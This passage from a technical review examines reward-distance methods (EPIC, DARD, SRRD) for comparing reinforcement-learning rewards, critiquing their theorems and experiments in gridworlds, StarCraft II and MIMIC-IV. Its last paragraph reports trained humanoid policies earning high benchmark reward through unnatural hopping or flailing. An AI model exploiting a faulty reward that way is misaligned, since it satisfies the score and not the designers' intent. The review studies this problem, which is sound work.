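| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
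| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₆) | none |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₄) | none |

When rewards are complete, SRRD leaves no residual shaping. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, it also avoids a flaw in DARD. The terms it adds then amount to ordinary potential shaping, so the canonicalized reward favours the same policies as the original. On the circular track where DARD gave a positive distance to two rewards that agree on every possible transition, SRRD correctly gives 0.

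The last two terms need transitions from states anywhere in the log to S₅ and S₆, and the log lacks most of these. It always contains some, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃, so its transitions from S₁ to S₅ and from S₂ to S₆ are among those needed. If the rest are missing, the shaping that remains is roughly as follows, again apart from a constant.

| Method | Leftover shaping when nearly all jumps are missing |
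|---|---|
| EPIC | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| DARD | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| SRRD | γ³E[Φ(S₅)] − γ²E[Φ(S₆)] |

Each row moves the potentials one step further and multiplies them by another γ. If the potential changes little from one state to the next, DARD leaves about 70% of the shaping and SRRD about 49% when γ = 0.7, the value in the main sparsity experiments. At γ = 0.99, they would leave 99% and 98%, so SRRD's advantage would mostly disappear. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that adding more rounds of terms would further reduce the remaining shaping but require increasing amounts of computation.

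SRRD addresses missing rewards but not unreliable ones. If a neural network supplies a value for every jump, SRRD's last two terms bring back EPIC's problem. For the learned corridor reward with an error of 0.1 × (x′ − x)², the canonicalized error for standing still would vary along the corridor by about 0.22 under SRRD and 0.25 under EPIC.

### What the robustness theorem assumes

Nyanhongo and colleagues support SRRD with a theorem about relative shaping error, which is the leftover shaping divided by an upper bound on the size of the canonicalized reward. They assume that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that both logs contain the same transitions, and that almost no transitions from a state to its successors are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward in absolute value, the error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

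The proof supports this ranking less strongly than it appears to. It bounds the leftover shaping by the same amount, 2M, for all three methods. The final bounds differ because the proof divides 2M by Z times the number of reward terms that remain when the jumps are missing, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. But more terms don't necessarily make the canonicalized reward larger, since averages can be small or cancel one another. The researchers acknowledge that the methods may not follow this order in practice. The powers of γ in the leftover shaping are a better argument for SRRD, but the proof drops them by rounding γ up to 1.

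SRRD also has a regret bound, adapted from EPIC's and twice as large. The bound requires S₃ and S₄ to have the same distribution, which is not true for a log of episodes that end at a goal.

### Varying coverage and movement

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the methods on a 20 × 20 Gridworld and a grid version of Bouncing Balls. In each, they generated a reward and a shaped version of it, with shaping between one and five times as large as the reward. They logged separate runs of a random policy for each version, then computed distances over the transitions that both logs shared. The correct distance was always 0. They varied the number of runs from 1 to 2,000 and averaged 200 trials at each setting.

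When one step in ten could take the agent to any state, SRRD's distance fell toward 0 with the least data. DARD usually came next, followed by EPIC, and the plain Pearson distance did worst. EPIC and DARD improved as the logs grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the logs always covered less than 10% of all triples, however many runs they contained. SRRD clearly did best in that case, and EPIC did almost no better than the plain Pearson distance, as the formula for its leftover shaping predicts.

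These trials test only whether a method recognizes equivalent rewards. A measure that always returned 0 would have scored best, so they don't show whether SRRD can distinguish good rewards from bad ones. SRRD's lead also depended on the rewards differing by shaping alone. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all four measures performed about equally.

Another test shows how far SRRD can be from the correct distance. The researchers used AIRL to learn a reward on a 15 × 15 grid from an agent that tends to move diagonally. They compared logs of shaped versions of this reward, so the correct distance was again 0. The table shows the results for logs of 100 trajectories and for a log of all feasible transitions.

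| Policy that collected the log | Share of feasible transitions | SRRD distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 43% | 0.60 |
| Diagonal | 75% | 0.56 |
| Biased toward the top | 14% | 0.63 |
| Biased toward the left | 13% | 0.62 |
| All feasible transitions | 100% | 0.58 |

Nyanhongo and colleagues treat 0.58 as the benchmark and conclude that unrepresentative policies move the distance away from it. But 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33 between equivalent rewards. Collecting more data can't fix this, because the rewards SRRD still lacks belong to impossible transitions. EPIC and DARD did worse, with distances between 0.63 and 0.70, close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards.

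### Filling in missing rewards by regression

Another option is to predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and neural networks in Bouncing Balls, and linear regression was the most accurate. Filling the gaps with predictions generally improved all three distances when rewards were polynomials of the state and action, especially in larger logs. It tended to make the distances worse when rewards were sinusoidal or random.

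Regression replaces undefined rewards with predictions that may be wrong, so the evaluator again faces the problem of learned rewards on impossible transitions. SRRD did best among the versions with predicted rewards, which the researchers say is because it relies less on those predictions.

### Classifying agents by their rewards

In a second experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used each distance to identify which agent, or which type of agent, had produced a set of trajectories. They computed a reward from each set and gave it the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a training set. They repeated each test 200 times. The seven domains included the strategy game StarCraft II and MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

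Each domain had four kinds of reward. One was a manual reward, such as a game's own score. The other three came from methods that infer a reward from behaviour: AIRL, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Maxent), and PTIRL, which searches for rewards that rank an agent's own trajectories above other agents' trajectories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Domain and reward | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
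|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, manual | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| StarCraft II, Maxent | 72.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| StarCraft II, AIRL | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| StarCraft II, PTIRL | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, manual | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, Maxent | 57.8 | 59.1 | 53.9 | 60.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, AIRL | 56.5 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, PTIRL | 58.9 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
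| Average, manual rewards, all seven domains | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Average, inferred rewards, all seven domains | 68.4 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations. DARD beat it on Maxent rewards in Bouncing Balls, AIRL rewards in StarCraft II and PTIRL rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. EPIC beat it on Maxent rewards in a simulated drone battle and PTIRL rewards in MIMIC-IV. All five losses were on inferred rewards, which may differ in ways that potential shaping can't describe. In the researchers' significance tests, SRRD was better than EPIC in 22 combinations and better than DARD in 24. Those tests treat the 200 repetitions as independent, although in MIMIC-IV they all draw on the same 409 patients.

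The accuracies are also hard to interpret as evidence about reward distances. In StarCraft II, the manual reward is the game's score, which follows the same rules for all ten types of agent. A perfect reward distance would therefore be close to 0 between any two of them, and accuracy would be near 10%. SRRD's 76.5% must come largely from differences in which transitions each agent recorded. This is useful for recognizing agents, but it means the distance reflects behaviour as well as reward. In MIMIC-IV, which sorts patients into five diagnosis groups, always choosing the largest group would be right 46% of the time.

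### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares EPIC, DARD and the STARC distances and describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. This matches the results for learned rewards in Reacher, but the two methods performed about equally on average in the random environments and the classification tests. The survey also recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains ground-truth rewards. However, the results on logged data show that ground-truth rewards for the recorded transitions alone aren't enough to compute the averages that EPIC and DARD use.

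A distance from the ground truth is also less useful if the ground truth is itself faulty. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, EPIC distances from the benchmarks' own rewards failed to predict benchmark scores. Two of the researchers also rated videos of trained policies. On the robot-arm tasks, their ratings of whether a policy completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores, so a faulty benchmark is unlikely to be the main reason for EPIC's failure there.

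On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the correlation was only 0.26. Nine of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. If an evaluator used policies that score well on such a benchmark to build the coverage distribution, the distribution would consist largely of hopping and flailing, and ordinary walking would hardly affect the distance.
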